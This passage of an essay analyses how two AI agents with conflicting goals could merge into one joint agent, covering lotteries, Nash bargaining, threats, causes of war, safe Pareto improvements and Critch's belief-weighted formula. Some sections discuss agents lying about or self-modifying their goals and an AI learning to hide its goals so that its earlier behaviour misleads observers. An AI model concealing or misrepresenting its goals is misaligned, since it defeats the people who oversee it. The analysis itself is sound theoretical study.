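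His main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are about to move. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and because Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob already does so well in the more likely case. Adding a chance of California to both options has reversed their choice between Atlanta and Boston, which violates the axiom.

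A weighted sum can produce the same plan if Alice and Bob set the weights after they hear about the job. Suppose Alice gains 2 units from living in Atlanta instead of anywhere else, while Bob gains 3 from Boston and 10 from California. With equal weights, Boston beats Atlanta by 3 to 2. If Alice's gains count double, Atlanta beats Boston by 4 to 3, and California still beats both with 10. The prospect of the job changed the weights they agreed on, but with those weights they would choose Atlanta over Boston whether or not California was possible, so they obey the axiom.

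Garrabrant also imagines that the offer suddenly falls through when the couple have never discussed what to do without California. They might still choose Atlanta, because they would have agreed on it if they had thought about it in time. This behaviour is called updateless, meaning that even after learning a fact, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning it. Here the couple have no agreed weights to apply, so they can only work out what they would have agreed.

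One critic replied that Bob should simply compensate Alice if they end up in Boston, which could leave both better off. Garrabrant answered that he had assumed efficient compensation is impossible. That assumption certainly holds in Dai's example, where the winner has nothing to offer that the loser wants.

But a joint agent that prefers to toss a coin will still prefer to toss after the coin has landed. Suppose it lands on staples. By the agent's own measure, making staples is now worth 0.98 × 0 × 0.99 × 1 = 0, and tossing again is worth 0.243. Unless something stops it, the agent will toss again, and it will have the same reason to do so after the next result.

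Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) observed something similar in people in *When Fair Isn't Fair*. In a typical task, one of twenty lottery tickets will win a prize. One household already holds the ten red tickets, and the subject decides who gets the ten blue ones. Most people give them all to a second household, so that each has an even chance. But when they learn that the winning ticket is blue, most people want to divide the blue tickets equally between the households. Dividing them this way whenever the winning ticket is blue would give the first household a 75% chance overall, because it would win every time the ticket is red and half the time when it is blue.

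If the joint agent tossed the coin again whenever staples won the first toss, and accepted the second result, paperclips would also have a 75% chance of winning. B's chance of success would be 0.25 × 0.99, or about 0.25, and B would have done better in a war.

Andreoni and colleagues explain that anyone who judges lotteries only by their consequences and strictly prefers in-between odds will want to revise the result like this. They found that subjects varied, but concluded that the most common attitude was instead a preference for applying a simple rule of equal treatment at each stage. Many subjects planned the later reallocation in advance. When offered a chance to commit, about 40% strictly preferred to do so and about 30% preferred to stay flexible. These subjects were dividing prizes between other people, so their behaviour is weak evidence about AIs. Still, B should be wary of a joint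 agent that is free to act on either motive.

*On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay, defends agents that break the axiom. It relies on Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must obey the axiom if it always carries out its plans and, at each step, considers only what can still happen. So an agent can break the axiom and still carry out its plans, as long as it also considers things that can no longer happen. Such an agent chooses the best plan for the whole sequence of choices and sticks to it, so nobody can exploit it by tempting it to switch halfway. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this policy resolute choice.

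Gustafsson doesn't think this works. If the joint agent prefers, all things considered, to toss again, making staples means acting against its own preference at the moment of choice, which he regards as irrational. If it has made itself unable to toss again, it must have had the further option of binding itself at the start. For example, sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast and sailing past them untied were different options for Odysseus, with different results.

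A merger can provide this further option if A and B hand over their resources before the draw and then build an agent that wants what the draw selected. This binds them to the result, so neither has to be resolute afterwards. Gustafsson notes that binding oneself may have drawbacks. One drawback here is having to build the joint agent, which A should accept as long as it lowers A's chance of success by less than 0.19, the difference between A's chance with the coin and its chance in a war.

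### Why the handover comes before the draw

Ngo's practical objection to tossing a coin is that the loser will want to back out. Whether the loser can do so depends on when the agents give up their power.

Suppose A and B toss the coin before either hands over its resources, and staples win. A would then fight, because fighting gives it a 0.3 chance of success and handing over its resources gives it none. B would do the same if paperclips won. Both can foresee this, so tossing the coin first does not resolve their conflict.

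If A and B hand over their resources before the draw, the loser may regret the result just as much but will have nothing left to fight with. The draw must also come before the joint agent has a settled goal. Suppose A and B build a joint agent that gives their goals equal weight, and then toss a coin to choose what it makes. If the coin selects paperclips, the joint agent will compare 0.49 for paperclips with 0.495 for staples, ignore the coin and make staples. They could design it to obey the coin, but then its goal would not be settled until the draw.

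| Order of steps | If staples win the draw | If paperclips win the draw | Chances of success for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw, delegate, build | A backs out and fights | B backs out and fights | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| Delegate, draw, build | The joint agent makes staples | The joint agent makes paperclips | 0.49 and 0.495 |
| Delegate, build with equal weights, draw | The joint agent makes staples | The joint agent still makes staples | 0 and 0.99 |

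So a merger by lottery survives Ngo's objection if the agents delegate everything before they draw, but not if they draw first. Delegating everything is a demanding condition in Dai's example, because A gets nothing from a successor that makes staples and so has reason to use any strength it has kept back, however slim its chances. If a hidden factory gives A a 5% chance of overthrowing the joint agent and making its paperclips, rebelling is worth 0.05 to A and obeying is worth 0. But when two agents with square-root utility split their metal evenly, each has a utility of 0.707 to lose by rebelling, so a 5% chance of taking everything wouldn't tempt either of them. A merger by lottery therefore needs a more complete handover than one that gives both agents a share.

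## How the agents settle the weights or the odds

In Dai's example, A and B both prefer a lottery to war as long as the chance of paperclips lies between about 0.31 and 0.70. They still have to pick a number in that range, and A wants the highest while B wants the lowest. John Nash published the best-known rule for choosing in such cases in 1950.

### Nash's rule

Suppose A and B are dividing a stock of metal, and each agent's utility is the share it receives. If they fail to agree, they will fight a war that destroys 60% of the metal and leaves A with an expected 0.3 and B with an expected 0.1. Nash's rule takes each agent's gain over its disagreement point, multiplies the two gains, and selects the outcome with the highest product. If A's share is x, the product is

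(x − 0.3) × (1 − x − 0.1) = (x − 0.3) × (0.9 − x).

This is zero at 0.3 and 0.9, where one agent gains nothing, and peaks halfway between them. A therefore gets 0.6 of the metal and B 0.4, so each gains 0.3.

The same numbers can serve as odds. If the metal were useful only as a whole, A and B could draw lots that give A a 60% chance of getting it. When the frontier is straight, Nash's rule always gives the midpoint of the acceptable range. In Dai's example, the rule gives paperclips a chance of about 0.50 if each agent has a 0.3 chance of winning a war, and about 0.30 if A has a 0.2 chance and B has a 0.6 chance.

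Nash listed four requirements for a reasonable rule and proved that only this one meets them all:

- The outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
- If the two agents' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- The outcome doesn't change if an agent multiplies all its utilities by a positive number or adds a constant to them.
- If some outcomes become unavailable, but the agents can still have the one they would have chosen, they still choose it.

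The proof uses a supporting line again. It starts with the outcome that has the highest product and rescales both utilities, as the third requirement permits, so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and this outcome is (1, 1). Every attainable point now lies on or below the straight line from (2, 0) to (0, 2), because some mixture of (1, 1) with a point above that line would have a product higher than 1. If the agents could reach every point on or below the line, their positions would be interchangeable, so the first two requirements would select (1, 1). By the fourth requirement, the agents still choose (1, 1) when the points they can't reach are removed.

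Nash's rule also yields weights for the joint agent. At the peak, a small move along the frontier leaves the product of the agents' gains unchanged, so w_A/w_B equals B's gain divided by A's gain, and the agent that gains less gets the higher weight. If both agents have square-root utility, A's fallback is worth 0.5 and B's is worth nothing, the product peaks when A gets 71% of the metal. A then gains 0.34 and B gains 0.54. The weights are therefore about 1.57 to 1, and a joint agent with these weights will divide the metal the same way. When utility is linear, the gains and the weights are equal, so the joint agent is indifferent between divisions, and A and B need a lottery or a fixed division.

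In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, which replaces the fourth requirement with, roughly, the requirement that an agent never lose because its own possibilities have improved. Their rule gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum gain, which is the most it could gain if the other got only its fallback. In the metal example, each could gain at most 0.6, so each gets half of that and the result is the same as Nash's. But suppose B can't use more than 0.4 of the metal. Nash's rule still gives 0.6 and 0.4, since that division remains possible. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, B's maximum gain falls to 0.3, so each agent gets two-thirds of its maximum and the shares become 0.7 and 0.3. Both requirements sound sensible, but A would prefer Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule here and B would prefer Nash's, so the agents may have to bargain over the rule as well.

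### Threats

Now suppose A builds a bomb that would destroy whatever B had left after a war, so B's fallback drops from 0.1 to 0. The product becomes (x − 0.3) × (1 − x), which peaks at x = 0.65, so A gains 0.05 of the metal without ever using the bomb.

When two agents with linear utility divide a total of 1, Nash's rule gives A

½ × (1 + A's fallback − B's fallback),

so every unit of harm that A can threaten is worth half a unit to A. Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, puts the same point in money: an agent that can do something its opponent would pay $1,000 to prevent can demand $500 for not doing it. The threat can even be one that would hurt A. If using the bomb would also lower A's own fallback from 0.3 to 0.25, A would still get 0.625, which is more than it would get without a bomb. So agents that expect to use this rule have a reason to keep inventing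 nastier weapons.

Slepnev thinks the hardest part of bargaining theory is telling bargaining apart from extortion. Nash's rule takes the two agents' fallbacks as given, whatever caused them. B's fallback might be zero because B has no factory, or because A is threatening to bomb the one it has. Banning bombs wouldn't solve the problem, because A can also refuse any deal that gives it less than 90% of the gains. This is also a threat to leave B worse off than it could be, but an agent that never refuses an offer can't bargain.

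One participant in a forum discussion accepted that if a paperclip maximiser has a button that can destroy half of what the other agent values, the merged agent will give paperclips more weight. Another replied that agents would then have a reason to build such buttons, which could start an arms race and end in war. The first answered that the agents would take the possible race into account while bargaining, so they would never have to run it. This works only if the agents can agree on how the race would have gone.

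Diffractor traced the problem to the assumption that having more options never makes an agent worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. If that car gains a steering wheel, the opponent can start demanding that its driver swerve some of the time. Likewise, B might pay a lot to avoid a bomb that nobody can disarm, but this doesn't mean B should pay A not to use a bomb that A controls.

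Diffractor's tentative remedy is to count only fallbacks that each agent would choose if talks failed, given what the other would do. If using the bomb would leave A worse off, A would have no reason to use it, so the threat doesn't count and A's share returns to 0.6. If using it would make no difference to A, the test doesn't clearly rule the threat out. Diffractor also points out that many pairs of fallbacks usually pass the test, with no principled way to choose between them, and that it is unclear how to extend the idea to more than two agents. One reader objected that agents could change their preferences before the talks so that they would want to carry out the threat.

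Dai once suggested another defence, for a scheme in which an AI negotiates for each member of a group. The designers would build each AI to treat no outcome as worse than the status quo. B would then be as content with 0 as with 0.1, so the bomb would have no effect on it. But this requires somebody to design the negotiators, whereas A and B already have their goals. It also leaves B with no reason to prevent real harm that would take it below the status quo.

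### Would rational agents ever fight?

Any division that gives A more than 0.3 of the metal and B more than 0.1 is better for both than war. *The puzzle of war* calls this set of deals the bargaining range. Some people argue that sufficiently rational agents will never fight, because war always wastes something. They would instead predict how the war would go and divide the resources in that proportion.

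This argument assumes that the agents can agree on how the war would go and can bind themselves to a deal. In 1995, Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states might fail to do so: they have private information that they have an incentive to hide or misrepresent, and they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. He also considered indivisible prizes, but A and B can draw lots for those.

Private information can make war a reasonable gamble. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B's fallback is 0.1 and a 30% chance that B has a hidden army, which raises the fallback to 0.5. A's own fallback is 0.3 either way, and A can make one final demand. If A demands half of the metal, B will accept whether or not it has an army. If A demands just under 0.9, B will accept only if it has no army, so A expects about 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. This is more than the 0.5 A would get from the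 lower demand, so A makes the higher one and accepts a 30% chance of war. B can't solve this by telling A it has an army, because it would say the same if it had none. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, describes the same trade-off between risk and reward.

Both sides can also be too confident at the same time. *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) discusses the theory that countries fight because each has private reasons to expect a good result, and stop once the fighting has made their estimates agree.

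A and B may not be able to avoid this by designing a better way to negotiate. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that often no procedure will secure every worthwhile deal. Suppose A owns a site whose value to each agent could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and each agent knows only its own value. Ideally, B would get the site whenever B values it more than A does. Suppose the site is worth 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B. Under the standard method for getting both to report their values honestly, B pays 0.4, the lowest value it could have reported and still got the site. A receives 0.6, the highest value it could have reported and still sold. Somebody else would have to supply the 0.2 difference.

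Without a subsidy, even the best procedure transfers the site only when B values it at least 0.25 more than A does. This misses 44% of the worthwhile transfers and loses 16% of the possible gains. The same problem can arise in a merger if A and B don't know each other's fallbacks or goals.

The theorem doesn't apply, though, if one deal is certain to suit both agents. An even split was such a deal in the example of the hidden army, but A preferred to gamble. The theorem also assumes that agents can't prove what they know, and AIs may be able to prove more than people can.

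Commitment problems arise even when both agents have complete information. Suppose A is growing quickly and could take all the metal next year. B would accept a permanent share of 0.4, but A can't commit now to honouring the deal later. B therefore does better by fighting now for an expected share of 0.1 than by waiting and losing everything.

Corchón and a co-author (2009) modelled two rational, fully informed countries that can't make binding agreements. One country can often prevent war by giving the other money. Usually the rich country pays the poor one, which then has more to lose, but if the rich country is good enough at fighting, the poor one pays. Transfers fail when the countries' resources are very unequal or when war is cheap. A merger goes much further than a transfer, since both agents give everything to a successor that neither controls, but B must still survive until the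 handover.

### Incompatible demands

Even if A and B have solved both of Fearon's problems, they can still disagree about how to divide the metal based on a predicted war. If A has a 75% chance of winning the 40% of the metal that survives, dividing the whole stock in proportion to their chances gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. Nash's rule gives them 0.6 and 0.4 from the same prediction. If A commits to demanding 0.75 and B to demanding 0.4, their demands total 1.15 times the stock, so they go to war.

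Anthony DiGiovanni argues that superior intelligence may not keep AIs from conflict. Better technology can help two agents reach a deal they both want. But if they want different deals, each may try to commit itself before it learns the other's demand, because an agent that waits may have to give way. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict, since fair demands are less risky, but he sees no guarantee that agents with different histories and beliefs will all consider harsh demands too risky.

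*A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how agents might settle the weights or the odds. Each AI chooses a program to bargain for it, and the bargaining starts when both know which programs they face. A program might demand everything if it can prove that the other will give in. Otherwise, it might insist on at least half and fight if refused. Before the bargaining starts, an AI can commit to part of its program, prepare, or close the channel through which it would learn of the other's commitments. Closing the channel shows the other AI that an early demand can't influence it, but the other AI may have closed its own channel too.

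Unlike most models in game theory, this one doesn't assume that the AIs reach an equilibrium, in which each has chosen the best response to the other. This makes war easier to explain, but also means we can't use the model to estimate how likely war is.

One reader suggested a less drastic commitment. Suppose each side demands 51% and destroys anything the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Each side ends up with 47%, so the clash wastes only 6% of the resource.

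### Finding out who would win

If private information causes wars, A and B could try to share it before they fight. But showing a secret weapon may make it useless. In the forum discussion about rational agents and war, one participant proposed that B first commit to giving A a larger share if an agreed check confirms A's advantage. B could make this commitment by building a successor that visibly contains the promise. A would then have a reason to submit to the check.

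Others replied that even mentioning an advantage helps B look for it, and that the advantage might itself be a way to cheat on commitments. Someone else doubted that the agents would agree to such a check, because a lack of information serious enough to cause a war might also stop them from agreeing to share information.

Another proposal from the same discussion is to simulate the war, or fight it over 1% of the universe, and treat the result as binding. In the metal example, fighting over 1% of the stock would destroy only 0.6% of the total. If the winner then took everything else, A would expect about 0.75 and B about 0.25, both well above their fallbacks. But a simulation is only as accurate as the information the agents put into it, so A must either reveal its secret weapon or leave it out and do worse. A small real war doesn't depend on information the agents supply, but it shows B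 how the weapon works, and some weapons may not work on a small scale. B might also refuse because it hopes to get 0.4 by bargaining.

### Refusing unfair offers

B can try to make unfair demands unprofitable. Suppose B considers 0.6 and 0.4 fair, and A demands 0.75. B can accept with a probability q low enough that A expects no more than 0.6:

0.75q + 0.3(1 − q) ≤ 0.6, which gives q ≤ 2/3.

If B accepts 65% of the time, A would have done slightly better by making the fair demand.

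| What happens | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 0.6 and B accepts | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A demands 0.75 and B always accepts | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A demands 0.75 and B accepts 65% of the time | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| A demands 0.75 and B always refuses | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* gives a version without chance. Two agents will play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. If you think 12 each is fair, you should refuse a deal that gives you 9 and the other agent 14, or everybody will offer you that deal. But if the other agent honestly thinks that 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair, you can still partly cooperate by accepting 10 for yourself and 11 for it. This is safe because the other agent gets less than the 12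 it would have got by accepting your idea of fairness.

Stuart Armstrong proposed to waste less by giving each agent what the other considers fair for it. If A thinks a fair split is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and B thinks it is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, then A gets 0.6, B gets 0.25, and they waste 0.15. Neither can raise its own share by changing its idea of fairness. But either can lower the other's share without losing anything itself, so an agent with the slightest ill will can hurt the other or threaten to. Yudkowsky's version slightly penalizes an agent for doing this.

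Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that we already have a definition of a fair outcome, which threats make hard to find. DiGiovanni adds that firmness deters an agent only if that agent chooses its demand in response to the other's policy. If A has locked in its demand without looking at B's policy, refusing 35% of the time only gives B a 35% chance of war. A might also decline a gentler procedure such as Yudkowsky's, because B might demand more once B knows it will avoid the worst kind of conflict.

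### Safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda of April 2026 focuses on making failed bargaining less destructive. One way to do this is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves them all better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, A and B can keep making the same demands as before, without agreeing on what is fair, and accept the outcome of a simulated war in place of a real one only if those demands clash.

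In one of the agenda's examples, A and B are negotiating a merger and must agree on their successor's values. A demands a 50% share of those values, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Each could add a clause that if the talks fail, both will try to take over without using the device. Their demands would still clash, but the result would no longer be a catastrophe for both.

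*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) describes programs that each have a default strategy and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. If both programs' rules give the same replacement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) studies a related method, in which the agents settle their dispute by playing a harmless "token game". In one example, an outcome worth v to a player in the original game is worth 0.5v + 2.5 in the token game, so 0 becomes 2.5 and 4 becomes 4.5. Because each player ranks the outcomes as before, the paper assumes the agents will play the same way. Both then do better than in the original game, whichever outcome they reach. If outsiders can bet on the result, such improvements exist for nearly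 every game in which the players' interests are not completely opposed.

Another method is to adopt a surrogate goal. Suppose A builds a successor that cares about a worthless statue slightly more than about A's paperclip factory. B can then get the same concessions by threatening the statue, but if B carries out the threat, A loses nothing it originally valued.

B might turn down a change that is better for both agents, because A may demand more if a failed negotiation would harm it less. B should therefore take part only if A would have made the same demands without B's participation. To check this, B must know what A's program would have done in a situation that never arose. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that such conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. A and B might also insist on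 different improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which each agent will choose to take part and do at least as well as if it had given in to the other's demand. If A demands 0.75 and B demands 0.4, these conditions guarantee A at least 0.6 and B at least 0.25, the same shares as under Armstrong's proposal. The proof assumes that agents commit simultaneously, can verify what each other's programs would have done, and don't expect to be punished for taking part. The Center's agenda lists these assumptions as open problems and says that one of the algorithms needs reworking because it invites exploitation. Safe Pareto improvements are therefore a promising way to limit the damage when A and B fail to agree, but they don't determine which weights A and B should choose.

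### Lying about goals

All these rules depend on what A and B want, and either may lie about it. A could gain by claiming that its square-root utility was linear, both with fixed weights and under Nash's rule. If both agents have square-root utility and no fallback, honest bargaining under Nash's rule gives each of them half of the metal. A's claim changes the product to x × √(1 − x), which peaks when A gets two-thirds. A's true utility rises from 0.71 to 0.82 and B's falls from 0.71 to 0.58. The lie works because Nash's rule favours agents that are less afraid of risk.

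An agent can also invent a demand to trade it away. One forum participant imagined someone whose ideal amount of some good is 6. This person could program an AI negotiator to want 12 and to settle for 6 in return for concessions on something else.

Inspecting an agent's code might expose a lie, but Ngo pointed out that the agent can make the lie true. In his example, A falsely claims to get very angry without cake, and says it therefore deserves more. A then modifies itself so that it really does get angry, and invites B to look. In the metal example, A could give itself linear utility. It would still want paperclips, so by its original standards it would have gained a sixth of the metal and given up little. The main drawback is that if the talks failed, it might take gambles that it would once have refused.

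Another participant suggested a rule that first computes how each agent would want to modify its goal to manipulate the original rule, then applies the original rule to the modified goals. The agents would then have no reason to modify themselves, but the outcome would be the same as if they had. Someone else noted that this outcome is hard to predict, because each agent's best modification depends on the other's.

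If A and B have many separate questions to settle, they could instead limit how often each may claim that a question is especially important. With enough questions, lying gains them almost nothing. But they must know beforehand how often each agent really has strong preferences, and the most important terms of a merger may depend on a single question.

Dai replied to Ngo that merging agents should agree on a way to find out each other's real goals, perhaps from records or reconstructions of how each AI was trained. The merger shouldn't rely on the goals the agents report, or even on the goals they currently have. He thought a superintelligent AI could probably guess another's real goals well anyway, which would make lying a less serious problem.

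Ngo doubted this because agents that get better at detecting deception also get better at deceiving, so an agent can't easily predict the goals of another that is equally intelligent. An AI's behavior when it was less capable may not help, because it is hard to tell an AI whose goals have really changed from one that has learned to hide them. He also argued that if agents can find out each other's real goals, they don't need to prove them by rebuilding themselves under supervision. This isn't quite right, since A may know exactly what B wants and still need a way to stop B from keeping its factories.

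Another participant thought that AIs might learn to reveal their inner workings to each other in a verifiable way, provided the other side does the same. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place so that, if a flock of geese set off the radar, the spies could report that no attack was coming. AIs that can choose to be transparent would often have good reason to do so. But if A had changed its goal before the exchange, B would see only the new goal and would still need Dai's records to learn the original one.

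## Merging agents that disagree about the facts

Until now A and B have agreed about the facts and differed only in what they want. Dai used the example of a locked safe to show that different beliefs can also block a merger. The contents are worth 3 units, and each attempt to open the safe costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units. An agent that is 90% sure of its guess expects to get 2.7 units for the 2 it spends, so it tries. In Dai's full version, two agents find the safe, and each is 90% sure of a different combination, so each would try if it were alone.

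Now suppose they merge into an agent whose beliefs are the average of theirs. Dai gives this joint agent a probability of 0.45 for each combination. An attempt is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units, which is less than 2, so the joint agent tries neither. (If each original agent gave its remaining 10% to the other's guess, the average would be 0.5 and an attempt would be worth 1.5, still less than 2.) Both agents can foresee that the joint agent won't try for a prize that each is almost certain it could win, so both refuse to merge.

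Sharing all their evidence before merging might not settle the disagreement between Dai's agents, because they have different priors, meaning different beliefs before seeing any evidence. A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann implies that two rational agents can't go on disagreeing, but it assumes that they started with the same prior and that their current estimates are common knowledge between them. Andrew Critch argued in a 2020 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan that these assumptions are very far from true of people. AIs may be better than people at sharing evidence, but two AIs with different designers have no particular reason to start from the same prior.

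### How the weights shift

In 2017, Critch worked out what a joint agent must do to reach the Pareto frontier when the two sides disagree about the facts and each measures its prospects by its own beliefs. After every observation, the joint agent should choose the action that maximises

w_A × P_A × (A's expected utility, by A's beliefs) + w_B × P_B × (B's expected utility, by B's beliefs).

Here P_A is the probability that A initially assigned to everything the joint agent has since observed, assuming the actions it took, and P_B is the same for B. The joint agent uses A's beliefs to judge what is good for A and B's beliefs to judge what is good for B, and never averages the two. It gives more weight to whichever agent predicted the observations better.

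Suppose both weights start at 0.5. A gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1. If it rains, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If it stays dry, the ratio is 1 to 9. If each agent repeats its forecast for the next day and it rains on both days, the ratio is 81 to 1.

The proof begins with the supporting line, which still exists when each agent judges policies by its own beliefs. Any policy on the frontier therefore maximises w_A × (A's expectation) + w_B × (B's expectation) for some pair of weights.

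We can now imagine a coin that lands on A with probability w_A and on B with probability w_B, with the weights scaled to add up to 1. If it lands on A, the world works as A believes and only A's utility counts. If it lands on B, the same goes for B. An agent that lives in this imaginary world and can't see the coin has the weighted sum above as its expected utility, so the best policy for that agent is also the best policy for the merger.

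Finally, an ordinary agent in that world would use its observations to infer how the coin had landed. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities that it landed on A and on B are proportional to w_A × P_A and w_B × P_B, which are the shifted weights in the formula. If A and B share the same beliefs, P_A and P_B are always equal, so the weights never shift and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

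The proof also weakens Dai's suggestion that such agents can only merge into an "irrational" one. The joint agent acts like an ordinary expected utility maximiser that is unsure which of two worlds it lives in, so it has no reason to undo its earlier decisions, unlike a joint agent that likes coin tosses.

In the safe example, a joint agent that follows the formula with equal weights will try both combinations and, if one works, give the contents to the agent that guessed it. Each agent then expects at least the 2.7 units it would have expected alone. They can do better if the joint agent tries the combinations one at a time. If the first works, a dollar is left over, which the joint agent can also spend on the successful guesser. If a fair coin decides the order, each agent expects 0.9 × (½ × 5 + ½ × 3) = 3.6 units, so both should prefer to merge.

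### The merger as a bet

Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 each would get if the robot always cut the cake in half.

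No fixed pair of weights achieves this. If each person's weight is less than twice the other's, the robot always cuts the cake in half and each gets 20. If Alice's weight is more than twice Bob's, she always gets the whole cake. If it is exactly twice Bob's, the robot is indifferent between these options, but Bob still can't expect more than 20.

Critch interprets the shifting weights as settling bets. Alice and Bob have in effect bet on the colour of the cake, with the cake as the stake. If both would like to make another bet that the joint agent could settle, its policy isn't on the frontier yet. The joint agent must therefore settle a small bet after every observation, including observations that neither side would otherwise care about.

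Critch also offers a stranger reading, in which the joint agent treats the imaginary coin as a fact about morality. It assumes that either the world works as A thinks and paperclips are the right goal, or the world works as B thinks and staples are. When it rains, the joint agent becomes more confident that it ought to make paperclips. Critch suggests that people who feel they have discovered a moral truth by observing the world may be going through something similar. But for A and B this reading only illustrates the formula, since forecasting rain well does not make paperclips more valuable.

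### What the worse forecaster loses

Both sides like a bet because both expect to win, but at least one of them is wrong about the odds. Suppose A and B are dividing a stock of metal, both have square-root utility, and their forecasts for rain are again 0.9 and 0.1. The joint agent will see tomorrow's weather before it divides the metal. Weighting their utilities 9 to 1 in favor of the better forecaster gives that forecaster 98.8% of the metal. A and B could also agree to limit the shift in weights, for instance to 2 to 1.

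| Weights after the observation | Winner's utility | Loser's utility | Each agent's expectation beforehand | Each agent's expectation if the true chance of rain is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (no bet) | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 0.850 | 0.671 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.970 | 0.243 | 0.897 | 0.606 |
| 9 to 1 (full bet) | 0.994 | 0.110 | 0.906 | 0.552 |

By their own beliefs, A and B both do best with the full bet. But if the chance of rain is actually 50%, the bet makes both of them worse off on average. In this example, a limit of 4 to 1 takes away only about 0.01 of what each agent expects and more than doubles what the loser gets.

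Small disagreements can have large effects if they last. Suppose A says every day that the chance of rain is 60%, B says 50%, and it rains on 60% of days. If neither learns from the record, A's weight will be about 7.5 times B's after 100 days and more than 1,500 times B's after a year. If B learns to forecast as well as A, the weights will stop shifting, but B can't expect to regain the weight it has lost.

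Critch told Filan that he doesn't recommend the formula for running a shared AI. He worries that people might sign up because the terms look excellent by their own beliefs, and then find that the system serves them less and less. He saw a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. A deal that leaves no possible gains unused is more likely to be one that everyone prefers to their fallback, but they may prefer it partly because of their own mistakes. Filan replied that the stock market also rewards people who know more, and that it seems stable. An investor who knows little can also buy a bit of everything. Critch answered that the market gives a great deal to the best predictors, and cited the Occupy Wall Street protests as evidence that not everybody accepts this. A and B could protect themselves by limiting the shift or by sharing what they know before they fix the terms.

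Sharing information raises another bargaining problem. If B has seen satellite pictures of the approaching clouds and A hasn't, Critch suggests that A might accept a lower weight in exchange for seeing them. The theorem doesn't cover this trade because it assumes that A and B already know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. Critch also warns that an agent may misreport its beliefs if this gets it better terms.

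### Would the loser still accept the terms?

Critch and Russell say that contracts with built-in bets could make negotiations more successful if the parties still uphold them after the bets are settled. Once it has rained, B has little reason to do so. The full bet leaves it with a utility of 0.110, and it would fight if it could get more that way. As with a lottery, the remedy is that both agents must hand over everything before the joint agent makes its first observation.

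That stops B from leaving. B would prefer a higher weight now, but if it still trusts its forecasting method, it will put the rain down to bad luck and can still regard the original bet as sensible. When each agent repeats its forecast for the next day, B will think there is a 90% chance of dry weather, which would bring the weights back to 1 to 1.

If B decides instead that its forecasting method was poor from the start, it will wish it had never agreed. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each agent's prior is fixed and that only observations change its beliefs. Filan suggested that people can revise a prior by thinking longer, and Critch agreed that his framework handles this badly. Real AIs have limited time to think, so B may well discover an error after the handover that it could have found before. A and B could design the joint agent to look for and correct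 such errors, but they would have to agree on what counts as an error.

### Turning beliefs into goals

Some people on the forums avoid the problem of different beliefs by redescribing them as different goals, a trick they call "probability as caring". It works because only the product of an outcome's probability and its value affects an agent's choices. A participant in the discussion under *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017) gave the example of someone who is about to flip a coin and says that all good things will be worth nine times as much to them if it lands heads. This person will make the same decisions as someone who thinks heads has a 90% chance and values good things equally either way.

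We can do the same with the rain by having A and B both call the chance of rain 50%. To keep A's behaviour the same, we multiply the value A puts on paperclips by 1.8 if it rains and by 0.2 if it doesn't, since 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. We do the reverse for the value B puts on staples. Now A and B have the same beliefs and different goals, so a joint agent can use fixed weights. If it rains, paperclips count 1.8 times as much as usual and staples 0.2 times, again a ratio of 9 to 1, so the joint agent does exactly what it would have done with shifting weights.

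The trick fails if one agent gives an event a probability of zero, because no multiplier turns zero into a positive number. The same participant suggested letting the other agent have everything if that event happens, since the first agent doesn't care what happens in a case it considers impossible. Critch's formula does this too. An agent certain that it won't rain permanently loses all its weight if it does, so A and B should be careful about what they rule out completely.

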